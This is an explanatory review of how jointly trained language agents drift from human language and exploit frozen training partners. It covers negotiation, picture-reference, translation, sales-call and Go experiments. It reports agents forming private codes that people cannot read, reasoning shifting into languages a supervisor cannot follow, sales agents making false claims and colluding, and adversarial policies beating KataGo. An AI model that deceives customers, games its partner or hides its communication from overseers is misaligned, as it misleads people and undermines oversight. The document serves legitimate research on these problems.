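The language held up well. Few of the people appeared to realise they were negotiating with a program. The trained agent predicted what people write almost as well as the supervised one, with a loss only 0.07 nats per token higher on held-out dialogues. Lewis and colleagues point out that even this small increase could reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English.

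The bargaining skill did not carry over nearly as well. Reinforcement learning took the agent from a draw to a clear win against the frozen model, but its average score against people fell from 4.7 to 4.3. When it reached a deal with a person, it earned slightly more than the supervised agent (6.4 against 6.2), so the decline came from failed negotiations. If it had reached deals with people as often as the supervised agent did, it would have averaged about 4.9.

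Lewis and colleagues conclude that pursuing goals also beat imitation in dialogues with people. The goal-pursuing agent trailed its human partners by 0.7 points, compared with 1.1 for the imitating agent, but it did not score higher itself. The highest score against people, 5.2, came from adding planning to the supervised model, without reinforcement learning.

The frozen model, which had learned to predict human messages, compromised too readily. People would often rather walk away with nothing than give in to a stubborn opponent. Freezing the partner kept the meaning of an offer stable, but it also fixed the partner's tolerance for hard bargaining at a higher level than real people's.

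### Testing a frozen listener with people

The negotiation experiment can't show how much freezing helped without results for a partner that kept learning. Lazaridou and colleagues made that comparison in a picture game. The speaker saw two similar cartoon scenes and described one, and the listener had to pick it out. Human listeners chose correctly 81% of the time when the description was a caption someone had written for the target alone, and 97% of the time when a person had picked the caption with both scenes in view.

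A joint listener trained alongside the speaker. A fixed listener learned beforehand from human captions, chosen to share as few words as possible with the captions of the other scene, and then stopped learning. Several kinds of speaker played with these listeners, all but one of them starting from a network that had learned to write captions:

- **Reward fine-tuning** trained the captioning network on the listener's success, with or without a KL penalty that kept it close to its original version.
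- **Multi-task training** used the reward and the human captions at the same time, as in supervised self-play.
- **Reranking** froze the captioning network. It wrote 20 candidate captions, and a separate, trainable network chose one.
- **Reward from scratch** used no human captions.

The speaker that trained from scratch reached 98% accuracy with its joint listener and 50% with people, which is what they would get by guessing. The others did better with people:

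| Speaker | Joint listener | People, after joint training | Fixed listener | People, after fixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.82 | 0.62 | not tested | not tested |
| Reward and KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Reward and captions | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Reranker, product of experts | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Reranker, noisy channel | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

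The reward-and-captions speaker here is the version with the lower of two caption weights. The noisy-channel reranker estimates which picture a listener would choose after reading a caption, and factors in how likely the frozen network was to produce that caption. The product-of-experts reranker in the table scores how well each caption suits the pair of pictures.

Freezing the listener raised human accuracy for three of the four speakers. The individual changes are uncertain because Lazaridou and colleagues collected 400 human judgements per speaker for their main comparison, and chance could produce differences of 0.05 or 0.06 in samples of that size. The change in the gap between the training listener's accuracy and people's was more consistent. Freezing the listener shrank the gap from 0.10 to 0.06 with the KL penalty, from 0.23 to 0.12 with captions, and from 0.11 to 0.07 for the product-of-experts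 reranker. For the noisy-channel reranker, the gap was small with either kind of listener. A frozen listener's accuracy was therefore a better guide to human accuracy than a joint listener's, though it was still somewhat too high.

The KL penalty mainly repaired grammar. Without it, the speaker produced messages such as "it is camping camping", with the last word repeated many more times. The messages' average log-probability under a general language model was −442 without the penalty and −11.75 with it, compared with −8.63 for the original captioning network. But human accuracy rose by only 0.07 with the penalty.

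The original captioning network, without reward training, scored 0.78 with people. Reward fine-tuning left the speaker below that score, even with both a KL penalty and a frozen listener. Only the rerankers scored higher than the original network, probably because they kept human language in weights that the reward couldn't change. Choosing among 20 captions, as in best-of-n sampling, also limits the KL divergence from the captioning network to ln 20, or 3.0 nats, for the whole caption. A reranker can still drift in meaning within that limit. One came to use "tree" for the ground, as in "the tent is in the tree".

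### "Mike has a hat"

Lazaridou and colleagues then removed errors of grammar and accuracy altogether. In this version, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. The listener was a joint one, and they varied how much of the two networks the reward could change:

| Trained on the reward | Joint listener | People | Gap |
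|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker only | 0.88 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
| Reranker and speaker's vision | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Reranker and both agents' vision | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.08 |

As more of the system trained on the reward, the agents understood each other better, but people understood the speaker less well. In one game the speaker sent "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both pictures, so a person could only guess, but the trained listener picked the right one. The sentence had acquired some extra meaning for the pair, an example of pragmatic drift. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest it might have meant a yellow hat, or something about the brightness of the picture.

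A code like this requires very little divergence from the reference model. A choice between two true sentences carries one bit of information, which is enough to tell two pictures apart. Suppose the reference model gives each sentence a probability of one half, and the speaker always uses one for the left-hand picture and the other for the right-hand one. The KL divergence is then ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.07, while the average reward for picking the correct picture rises from 0.5 to 1. The KL penalty would have to be about seven times as strong to cancel that gain.

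The code doesn't help with a frozen listener that reads both sentences as people do, because the listener still has to guess, whichever sentence it receives. Lazaridou and colleagues did not repeat the test on human-written captions with their fixed listener, so there is no direct measurement of this. The smaller gaps in the earlier comparison are the best evidence that freezing the listener works in practice.

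### Letting both sides learn

Freezing one model prevents it from improving at the task. This limited performance in the French–English–German translation game that Lee and colleagues introduced and Noukhovitch and colleagues used to test Elastic Reset. When Lee and colleagues trained both models on the German alone, the German BLEU score rose from 16.3 to 24.5, but the English score fell from 27.2 to 12.4. In one run, the English output used "punk" in 15 of the 35 test sentences where the human translation had "child". Freezing the French-to-English model prevented any drift but limited the German score to 22.4.

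Their remedy was to leave both models free and add two more rewards for the English:

- A general language model scored how likely the sentence was as English.
- A network that had learned to match captions with photographs scored how well the sentence fitted the photograph that the French described. This is called visual grounding.

With the largest language model, the language-model reward alone brought the English score back to 23.6, and adding grounding raised it to 24.8. The German scores, 27.7 and 28.1 respectively, were also higher than without these rewards. Grounding alone reached only 14.2 in English, since rewarding a match to a photograph does little to encourage writing "the" or putting verbs in the right place. The language-model reward alone also produced too many quotation marks, which are common in general text but rare in captions.

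The photograph-matching network works much like a frozen listener. It learned what English descriptions mean before the game began, and it rewards a message only for describing the right scene. The use of "punk" for "child" disappeared in the grounded runs, which fits this explanation. But the approach needs a photograph for every training sentence, and many language tasks have nothing comparable.

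Supervised self-play needs human examples instead. Lowe and colleagues found that agents do better when they learn from the human examples before playing together. If agents invent a code first, later human examples correct only the words that appear in them, and two words can end up with the same meaning. Each round of self-play usually made the agents worse at English until the next supervised round repaired the damage. Freezing the speaker during self-play helped slightly, probably by reducing this damage, but the differences between training schedules were small.

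Seeded iterated learning does without both a frozen partner and a continuing supply of human examples. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, took the idea from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. The procedure starts with a student that has learned from human data:

1. Copy the student to make a teacher, and train the teacher with its partner to earn reward. In the translation game this lasted 4,000 updates.
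2. Have the teacher translate a set of sentences.
3. Train the student briefly, for 200 updates, to imitate those translations.
4. Let the partner adapt to the student for 300 updates, then start again with a new teacher.

The short imitation stage acts as a filter. The student has time to pick up the teacher's regular habits but not all of its oddities. In most rounds, the student's English after imitation was more likely under a general language model than the teacher's. Lu and colleagues compared the method with several others in the translation game:

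| Method | German (task) | English (drift) | Photograph found from the English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 15.7 | 29.4 | 21.9% |
| French-to-English model frozen | 22.0 | 29.4 | 21.9% |
| Reward only | 27.1 | 14.5 | 9.7% |
| Supervised self-play, weight 0.1 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 13.6% |
| Supervised self-play, weight 1 | 27.4 | 29.7 | 23.7% |
| Supervised self-play, weight 5 | 24.6 | 30.8 | 23.5% |
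| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 | 21.7% |

Seeded iterated learning had the best German score and kept the English score where it started. Supervised self-play with a weight of 1 on the supervised loss scored within a point of it in German and did slightly better on both measures of English, so the choice between them depends mostly on whether suitable human data are available. In a small test, 22 people showed no significant preference for either method.

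Lu and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty towards a general model of English captions. Training with the penalty did worse on both languages than training on reward alone. They attribute this to the part of the penalty that rewards variety. The reference model also had no access to the French, as in Noukhovitch and colleagues' experiment.

The frozen runs by Lee and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues fix the speaker, the French-to-English model, so its English can't change at all. Neither group tests the closest counterpart of Lewis and colleagues' method, which would freeze the listener, the English-to-German model, and train the speaker. The speaker could then learn to produce better English that the listener can already translate.

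Seeded iterated learning has no permanent anchor, since each generation starts from the one before. When Lu and colleagues instead started every new student from the original model, the German score soon stopped improving. The English score dropped sharply when they stopped the procedure partway and continued with ordinary training, so the method has to keep running for as long as the model trains on the reward. Its English was also far from perfect, partly because the models were small. One translation, for a photograph of a man cooking burgers, was "a man doing the datadon a black barbecue".

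Longer training exposed weaknesses in both methods. A follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), found that under supervised self-play the English score collapsed suddenly after about 150,000 updates. A higher weight on the supervised loss only delayed the collapse. When it happened, the reward and the human examples began to push the model's parameters in opposite directions, possibly because the examples came from transcribed talks and the game used photograph captions. Seeded iterated learning didn't collapse, but its models became worse at predicting human translations.

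A combination of the two methods, which also trains each teacher on the human examples, avoided the collapse and gave the highest English score. It predicted human translations better than seeded iterated learning alone, but not as well as supervised self-play.

### Frozen partners for large language models

All of these systems are small by current standards, and their English was poor to begin with. Today's language models start out fluent, but a reasoning model has a similar problem to a speaker trained jointly with its listener. The same weights write the reasoning and read it to produce an answer, so training can change both how the model writes and how it interprets what it wrote. Sullivan and Koller found that separate training runs developed different ways of writing, even with the same starting model and data. That would be expected if the changes are partly arbitrary conventions,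 and it means that a model from one run may not follow the reasoning of a model from another.

In *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a strong "senior" model and a weaker, frozen "junior" model write each answer and its reasoning together, with a coin toss after every word to decide which writes the next. The senior earns a reward only if the joint answer is correct, so it has to write reasoning that the junior can continue. This is a stricter test than the picture game, where the listener only had to make a choice at the end.

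Both models were versions of Llama-2-7B working on school mathematics problems. The senior had learned from a dataset that repeats each calculation inside double angle brackets, and it used this notation in 99% of its answers. The junior did not use it. After 20 updates of tandem training, the notation had disappeared from the senior's answers. With the same reinforcement learning but no junior, the senior still used it in 99% of its answers.

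At that point, the senior's accuracy alone had fallen from 39% to 33%, while the junior's was 24%. Accuracy also fell in the run without a junior, from 40% to 34%. West and colleagues therefore blame the simple training method, which discarded wrong answers and so gave the model more practice on easy problems. Learning from wrong answers as well, and giving less weight to the junior's words, greatly reduced the loss.

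In the main experiments, training made every word of a successful answer more likely, including the words the junior had written. The senior was therefore partly copying the junior, which could remove the notation even if the junior had no trouble reading it. But the notation still vanished when the junior's words had less weight, so copying may not be the whole explanation.

Tandem training also favours human readers only if the junior's writing does. When the junior worked in German, French, Serbian or Bulgarian, the senior switched from English to that language within 50 to 80 updates, which would have made its output harder for an English-speaking supervisor to follow. West and colleagues warn that training both models could produce private codes, and they recommend additional anchors if both are trained.

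A more direct successor to the picture game shows that new conventions are not always a problem for people. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to describe the same four pictures several times to a listener model. They trained only the speaker, which learned to prefer the shortest description that the listener understood over any that were longer or failed.

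With human listeners and photographs, the speaker's messages became 41% shorter over a game while success rose by 16%. A speaker trained on success alone made its messages 7% longer. People could follow the shortened descriptions because they had seen the longer ones earlier in the same game. The agents in the "Mike has a hat" example had formed their convention during training, so a person who joined later had no way to learn it.

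The listener in Vaduguru and colleagues' training games could follow the shortened descriptions because it read the earlier rounds before each guess. Its weights never changed, but it could get more from a phrase at the end of a game than at the beginning. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) studies whether two different models with fixed weights can develop a shared protocol through their prompts and memory alone. Freezing a language model's weights therefore doesn't fully fix how it interprets messages. A designer who wants a partner that interprets messages consistently also has to control what the partner remembers, for example by clearing its context between games.

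## When does a policy exploit its frozen partner?

Training against a frozen partner rewards whatever works on that partner, including things that would work on nobody else. Suppose two players have 10 points to divide, and a policy can either propose an even split or demand 8 points for itself. Its frozen partner learned from people but gives in too easily:

| Proposal | Partner accepts | Policy's average | People accept | Policy's average |
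|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 95% | 4.75 | 90% | 4.5 |
| Demand 8 | 90% | 7.2 | 40% | 3.2 |

The best response to this partner is to demand 8 every time, which earns less with people than the even split would. The partner accurately models how people respond to even splits, so if most human proposals are roughly even, the error would barely affect its score on an ordinary accuracy test. Training still pushes the policy to exploit the error because doing so earns the most reward. Lewis and colleagues' negotiator had this problem when people were more stubborn than its frozen partner. Errors in the other direction are harder to detect. If the partner refuses an offer that people would accept, the policy stops making the offer, and its score doesn't show the reward it could have earned with people.

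A predictable partner is easier to exploit. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), customer-service agents trained with a simulated customer, a language model whose weights never changed. The experiment compared customer temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0, where a higher temperature makes replies more random. At 0.1, the agents' training reward rose faster and higher, but their results on a separate benchmark got worse.

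### What the policy loses with new partners

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, call this problem the static-counterpart mismatch and give a formula for its size. Let R be the reward for a whole conversation. Let w be the conversation's average probability with new partners, divided by its probability with the training partner. The policy is the same in both cases, so its own probabilities cancel and w depends only on the partners' replies. Then

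reward with new partners = reward in training − Cov(R, 1 − w),

where the covariance is taken over conversations with the training partner. The quantity 1 − w is high for conversations that new partners seldom produce. The policy therefore loses reward when its best-paid conversations are ones that depend on the training partner.

Weighting each training conversation by w turns the training average into the average with new partners, so the average reward with new partners is the training average of R · w. This equals the product of the averages of R and w, plus their covariance. Because w averages 1, the average reward with new partners is the average training reward plus the covariance of R and w.

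Suppose training produces two conversations equally often, with rewards of 1 and 0.4, so the average reward is 0.70. The first, which depends on a quirk of the partner, has a weight of 0.2, and the second has a weight of 1.8. With new partners their probabilities become 0.1 and 0.9, and the average reward falls to 0.1 + 0.36 = 0.46. The covariance is 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.24, which equals the drop in average reward.

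The formula works only if the training partner has some chance of giving every reply that a new partner might give. (*IB-RL* states this condition the other way round, but language models that sample their replies randomly normally satisfy both versions.) The chance of a particular reply may still be far too small to learn from. If new customers hang up at a certain phrase half the time and the training partner does so one time in a million, the weight is about 500,000, and training will probably never include such a call. A developer therefore can't rely on training conversations to estimate the loss in advance.

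The covariance also doesn't show why the reward fell. It is positive whenever new partners lower the reward, even if they are tougher and would lower any policy's reward. Telling this apart from exploitation requires testing a second policy with the same new partners.

### Fixed and co-trained partners compared

Wang and colleagues studied the problem in the negotiation game that Lewis and colleagues introduced. They trained Qwen models with 4 or 9 billion parameters. Some trained against a fixed partner, either another Qwen model of the same size or the much stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro. Others trained in pairs, where both models learned from the same conversations but had separate rewards and updates. The researchers then froze every policy and tested it on 1,000 new scenarios.

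The table gives results for the 9-billion-parameter models. The first figure is how often the two sides reached a deal. The figure in brackets is the policy's average payoff as a fraction of what all the items were worth to it, counting a failed negotiation as 0.

| Policy | With training partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against fixed Qwen | 89.7% (0.68) | 79.4% (0.29) | 59.6% (0.19) | 56.3% (0.34) |
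| Trained against fixed DeepSeek | 86.4% (0.53) | 88.4% (0.52) | training partner | 46.2% (0.30) |
| Co-trained, first of pair | 97.4% (0.55) | 94.8% (0.56) | 98.4% (0.57) | 71.9% (0.50) |
| Co-trained, second of pair | 97.4% (0.79) | 92.9% (0.63) | 92.7% (0.57) | 70.6% (0.49) |

The policy that trained against Qwen is the clearest case of exploitation. Its payoff fell by more than half against GLM-5.2, a model that none of the policies had trained with. The other three policies got 0.52 or more against GLM-5.2, so the difficulty of that partner alone doesn't explain the drop.

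The evidence that the DeepSeek-trained policy exploits its partner is weaker. Wang and colleagues emphasise that its agreement rate fell to 46.2% when it played a copy of itself, but it did about as well with GLM-5.2 as with its training partner. Playing a copy is a harsh test because two stubborn negotiators can deadlock even if neither relies on a partner's quirks. The co-trained policies also dropped to about 71% with their own copies, and DeepSeek without extra training reached agreement with itself only 75.3% of the time.

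Co-training didn't remove the mismatch either. The second policy of the pair took 0.79 from the partner it had trained with and only 0.57 to 0.63 from new ones, though it still did better with new partners than either fixed-partner policy.

Some of the advantage may come from better learning rather than less exploitation. Against DeepSeek, both co-trained policies earned 0.57, while the policy trained against DeepSeek earned 0.53. No policy can earn more against DeepSeek than a true best response to it, so the DeepSeek-trained policy must have fallen short of one. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) similarly reports that, in a card game, agents trained against their current selves did better than agents trained against one fixed strategy, even when that strategy was the opponent in the test.

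### Selling cars by telephone

In Wang and colleagues' second task, the agent makes a sales call in Chinese and tries to get a potential car buyer to accept a follow-up contact on WeChat. The 9-billion-parameter models trained first on about 50,000 transcripts of real calls and then with simulated customers. In the test, GPT-5.5 played 500 customers, and each policy called every customer three times.

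| Policy | At least one success in three calls | Three successes | Average success per call | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts only | 62.8% | 4.8% | 29.9% | 2.5% |
| Fixed Qwen customer | 78.8% | 10.4% | 42.9% | 13.5% |
| Fixed DeepSeek customer | 84.6% | 19.6% | 52.9% | 9.9% |
| Three fixed customers | 64.2% | 5.0% | 31.5% | 8.5% |
| Co-trained customer | 89.6% | 23.8% | 58.9% | 8.5% |

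In Wang and colleagues' headline figure of 89.6%, a customer counts as won if any of the three calls succeeded. Measured per call, co-training beat the best fixed partner by six percentage points.

At this size, every agent trained with reinforcement learning made more false claims than the one trained only on transcripts. Among the 4-billion-parameter models, the co-trained agent made false claims most often, at a rate of 28.6%, compared with 10.3% for the agent trained only on transcripts and 9.7% for the agent trained with a fixed Qwen customer. A sales tactic can therefore carry over to new partners because it misleads all of them.

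The new partners in both tasks were models. The only people involved in the tests were two annotators, who read 200 sales transcripts and judged whether the customer had really agreed. Each annotator matched the recorded outcome 92% of the time. This supports the scoring, but it doesn't show how any of these policies would do with a real customer.

### What can go wrong when both sides learn

When the seller and the customer shared a reward, co-training did much worse than no reinforcement learning. Only 38.0% of customers agreed in at least one of three calls, and false claims rose to 23.9%. According to Wang and colleagues, the two models had developed collusive conventions, patterns of conversation that raised their joint reward without making the seller more persuasive. The private codes in the picture games arose in much the same way. In another run, each side kept its own reward but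 the trainer compared both sides' rewards with a common average, and the agreement rate reached 78.8%.

Co-training also collapsed without two measures that slowed it down: sometimes pairing each side with an older version of its partner, and updating the two sides at different rates. When the researchers removed both, the seller's reward began to decline after about 25 rounds and did not recover, and the seller fell back on repetitive stock phrases. They stopped the run at round 39 of a planned 90. They never removed the measures separately, so either one might have been enough to prevent the collapse.

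The successful sales run had several anchors. The customer model started from real calls, was rewarded for realistic behaviour, and had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.02. It also learned at a tenth of the seller's rate and updated half as often. The comparison is therefore between a frozen partner and one that changes slowly under supervision. But co-training also helped with the negotiation models, which did not start from human dialogue.

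Adding more fixed partners did not help. The seller that trained with three did worse than those that trained with one. Wang and colleagues suggest that what the seller learned from two of the customers interfered with the strategy that worked on the third, DeepSeek, which gave the highest training rewards, but they did not test this. The seller had barely improved on its starting point, so the mixture of customers may just have been harder to learn from.

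A frozen partner can also give a misleading measure of progress. During co-training, the seller's success with a fixed customer model rose and then fell, even though the finished policy did best with GPT-5.5's customers. A developer who tracked progress with the fixed customer might have stopped the run too early.

### When a fixed partner is good enough

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to buy products from a fixed copy of the same model. The buyer learned useful skills from this single partner. The software intercepted any reply in which the seller went below its private cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from those concessions.

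The reward is the share of the gap between the buyer's budget and the seller's cost that the buyer keeps. On new products, the trained buyer earned 0.77 against the seller it had trained with, and GPT-5.4 earned 0.40 against the same seller. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, their rewards fell to 0.41 and 0.18. The trained buyer lost nearly half its reward, but GPT-5.4, which had never trained with the original seller, lost slightly more than half, which suggests that much of the drop came from the new seller bargaining harder. However, the trained buyer's deal rate fell from 92% to 75%, while GPT-5.4's stayed at about 91%, so some of the trained buyer's tactics probably depended on its old partner. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) reports that a trained seller transferred well to buyers with unfamiliar negotiating styles.

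Checking the seller against rules closes one kind of loophole, and making the partner resemble people should close others. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this with 283 human participants. They trained copies of a small assistant that differed only in the simulated user each was trained with. One user was a model prompted to play a person, and the other was the same model after further training on messages people had written to chatbots.

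The assistant that trained with the role-playing model earned more reward from it, but people preferred its conversations to the original assistant's only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant that trained with the human-based user to the original 58.1% of the time, and to the other trained assistant 57.3% of the time. Both simulated users had fixed weights, so the difference came from what each had learned before it was frozen. On a separate benchmark, the gap was largest in creative writing and negligible in mathematics and coding, where success depends less on how the user reacts.

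Using a larger model to play the user didn't help unless it had learned from human messages. One reason may be that models trained as assistants make unusually cooperative customers. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report that an agent based on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of its customer-service tasks with real users, but 82% to 84% when leading commercial models played the user. They also built a simulated user from human conversations and froze it. Agents trained with this simulated user did better with all nine new simulated users than agents trained with GPT-5.5 playing the user. Unlike Suh and colleagues, they did not test the trained agents with people.

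Training with difficult partners does not automatically produce better agents. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained agents with simulated users who left out information. On one benchmark, the performance of small models trained this way dropped less when users became less forthcoming, but only because these models did worse with forthcoming users.

### Weak play that beats strong agents

Research on adversarial policies, which are trained to beat one fixed opponent, shows that a frozen partner's strength offers limited protection against exploitation. Because the opponent is frozen, training the adversarial policy is an ordinary single-agent learning problem.

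Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while an adversarial blocker won 86% with less than 3% as much training as the runner. The adversary never stood up, and won because its body position confused the runner's network. A runner that couldn't see the blocker's position beat the adversary 99% of the time but did worse than usual against the normal blocker, so the adversary had not become good at blocking.

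The attack did not always work. In a sumo game where falling over meant losing, it beat one victim in 88% of games but did worse than ordinary opponents against two others. It also did poorly against four-legged robots, whose networks receive fewer measurements of the opponent's body.

Those robots were not especially skilled, so Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tried the same approach on KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. Their adversary used 14% of KataGo's training compute and could query its network while planning. It won 97% of games when KataGo searched deeply enough to play well beyond the best humans, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet amateurs could beat the adversary, because it relied on steering KataGo into a type of position it badly misjudged.

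Self-play guarantees protection against exploitation only once training has fully converged, and KataGo was superhuman on average but still far from convergence. If a developer had used KataGo as a frozen training partner and tracked only the win rate, the adversary would have looked like one of the best Go players ever made.

Other programs shared KataGo's weakness to some extent. The same adversary won 6.1% of games against one other strong program and 3.5% against another, and a human expert who studied its games learned to beat several programs without computer help. A policy that exploits a frozen partner can therefore learn a skill that works against other partners, but only those with the same weakness.

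These attackers were trained from scratch, and nothing in their training encouraged sensible play. A policy that starts from human behaviour and is trained with a KL penalty for departing from it would probably find such strategies less often, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Retraining the victim

One defence is to train the victim against its attacker. When Gleave and colleagues did this with the runner, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play normal opponents, but a second runner, trained against both kinds of opponent, avoided most of that damage. New adversaries then beat both runners at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original runner, this time by tripping them.

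KataGo's developers began 0.08% of its practice games from positions typical of the attack, and the original adversary's wins dropped to nearly zero. After further training against the updated program, the adversary won 47% of games with a variant of the same strategy.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after KataGo had practised such positions for longer, along with two others. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against frozen copies of each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers trained a new Go program with a different type of neural network. Each defended program examined 65,536 positions per move against an adversary trained to beat it:

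| Defence | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Different type of network | 78% |

The first two defences made attacks harder. An undefended KataGo had lost 82% of its games while searching about 15 times as many positions. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat every adversary from the earlier rounds. But another new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's training compute, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. Its win rate fell to 4% when KataGo searched 4,096.

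The defenders failed in the same way as a policy that overfits a frozen partner. Each learned to beat the attacks in its training games without learning the general idea behind them, which Tseng and colleagues say amateurs pick up easily. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar failure in the video game *StarCraft II*, where a stronger defence stopped working after the attackers retrained and their number changed.

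In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against known ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, if researchers can find a way to generate varied attacks with less computing power. They also suspect that self-play itself contributes to the vulnerability, because an agent that plays only against itself has little incentive to explore unfamiliar positions.

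## What do populations and past checkpoints protect against?

A policy that trains with one frozen partner can come to depend on that partner's weaknesses. Training with many partners should make this harder, because a trick that works on only one of them earns little reward. The partners may be agents learning at the same time, or checkpoints, which are frozen copies of an agent from earlier in its training. How much they help depends on how they differ from one another and whether any of them behaves like the people the policy will interact with.

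### Copying the best members

Some researchers use "population-based training" to mean training with many partners, but it began as the name of a method for choosing training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, describe a loop that works as follows for reinforcement learning:

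1. Start 10 to 80 agents with different random weights and settings, and train them in parallel.
2. At intervals, score each agent by its recent reward.
3. If an agent is in the bottom 20%, overwrite its weights and settings with those of a random agent from the top 20%.
4. Multiply each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8, then resume training.

On a set of 3D navigation and memory tasks, the loop reached an average score of 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for a random search over the same number of agents. The agents did these tasks alone, so the population gave them better settings and weights but no partners.

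Only the score can tie the agents to human behaviour. In a translation experiment, the score measured overlap with human translations, so the models that translated more like people were more likely to be copied. When agents play with one another, the score can favour whichever convention most of them already share. Suppose ten agents play the two-picture game in pairs, six using the English meanings and four the swapped ones. An English agent uses the same meanings as five of its nine possible partners and averages 0.56, while a swapped agent averages 0.33. The two lowest-ranked agents in each round copy English ones, so all ten use English after two rounds. If six agents start with the swapped meanings instead, all ten use those after two rounds.

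### Cycling and forgetting

Past opponents solve a different problem, cycling, which DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains with rock-paper-scissors. If an agent mostly plays rock, training against a copy of itself moves it to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock. Each version beats the one before, so a developer who compared only consecutive versions would think the agent was steadily improving.

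Fictitious self-play avoids this by training against a mixture of all past versions. Suppose 50 past versions played rock, 30 played paper and 20 played scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. Against a random past version, paper earns 0.3 on average, rock −0.1 and scissors −0.2. Paper stays the best choice for about the next 50 versions, until the pool holds enough paper for scissors to score as well. The swings slow down as the pool grows, and its mixture of moves approaches one third each, which no opponent can exploit. This guarantee covers two-player zero-sum games and applies to the pool as a whole, not to the latest version, which may still play a single move.

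Past opponents also protect against forgetting. A network that no longer trains against a strategy can lose the ability to counter it, because later updates change the same weights. Including past opponents keeps the old strategy in the training data. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) points out that they also give the learner a steadier target than a copy of the current policy, which changes with every update.

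The benefit varies between games. In a simulated sumo contest, *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) found that agents trained against only the latest opponent did worst. How far back to sample opponents seemed to depend on the robot's body. An untrained four-legged robot is still a useful opponent in a small ring, while an untrained humanoid falls over. But in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, training against the current policy beat training against checkpoints by 1 to 3 percentage points in win rate for one algorithm and by 4 to 6 for another. The paper suggests that the current policy is always an opponent of about the right strength, and that using older ones dilutes the training signal.

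### Two large opponent pools

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the simple pool of opponents used to train OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2. The system played its current self in 80% of training games and older versions in the other 20%, to avoid collapsing into narrow strategies. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0, then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Its win rate was still 99% without the 3,140 wins in which the human team abandoned the game. Berner and colleagues say they settled many details of the system without fully testing each one, so these results don't show how much the older opponents contributed.

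AlphaStar, which played *StarCraft II*, trained in a more elaborate pool that its developers called a league. Twelve agents trained in parallel for 44 days and kept adding frozen copies of themselves, which produced almost 900 players. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, gave the agents different jobs:

- **Main agents** (three) learned to beat everyone. They spent 35% of their games on self-play and 50% on past players of every kind. The last 15% went to past exploiters and to earlier main agents that they could no longer beat.
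- **Main exploiters** (three) trained against the main agents to find their weaknesses. Once an exploiter had beaten all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or had run out of time, the league kept a frozen copy and the exploiter started again from a policy trained on human games.
- **League exploiters** (six) searched for strategies that no player in the league could beat.

Main agents also played difficult opponents more often. If an agent beats an opponent with probability x, the weight on that opponent is (1 − x)^p. With p = 2, an agent that beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time would play 1%, 28% and 71% of its games against them, respectively.

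In smaller experiments on one map, self-play alone gave a rating of 1,519, close to the 1,540 from an equal mix of self-play and difficult past opponents. But self-play led to more forgetting. The agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions averaged 46%, compared with about 70% when training included past opponents. Training only on past opponents preserved old skills but was slow, giving a rating of 1,273 when it favoured difficult opponents and 1,143 when it treated all opponents equally. Adding both kinds of exploiter to the equal mix raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

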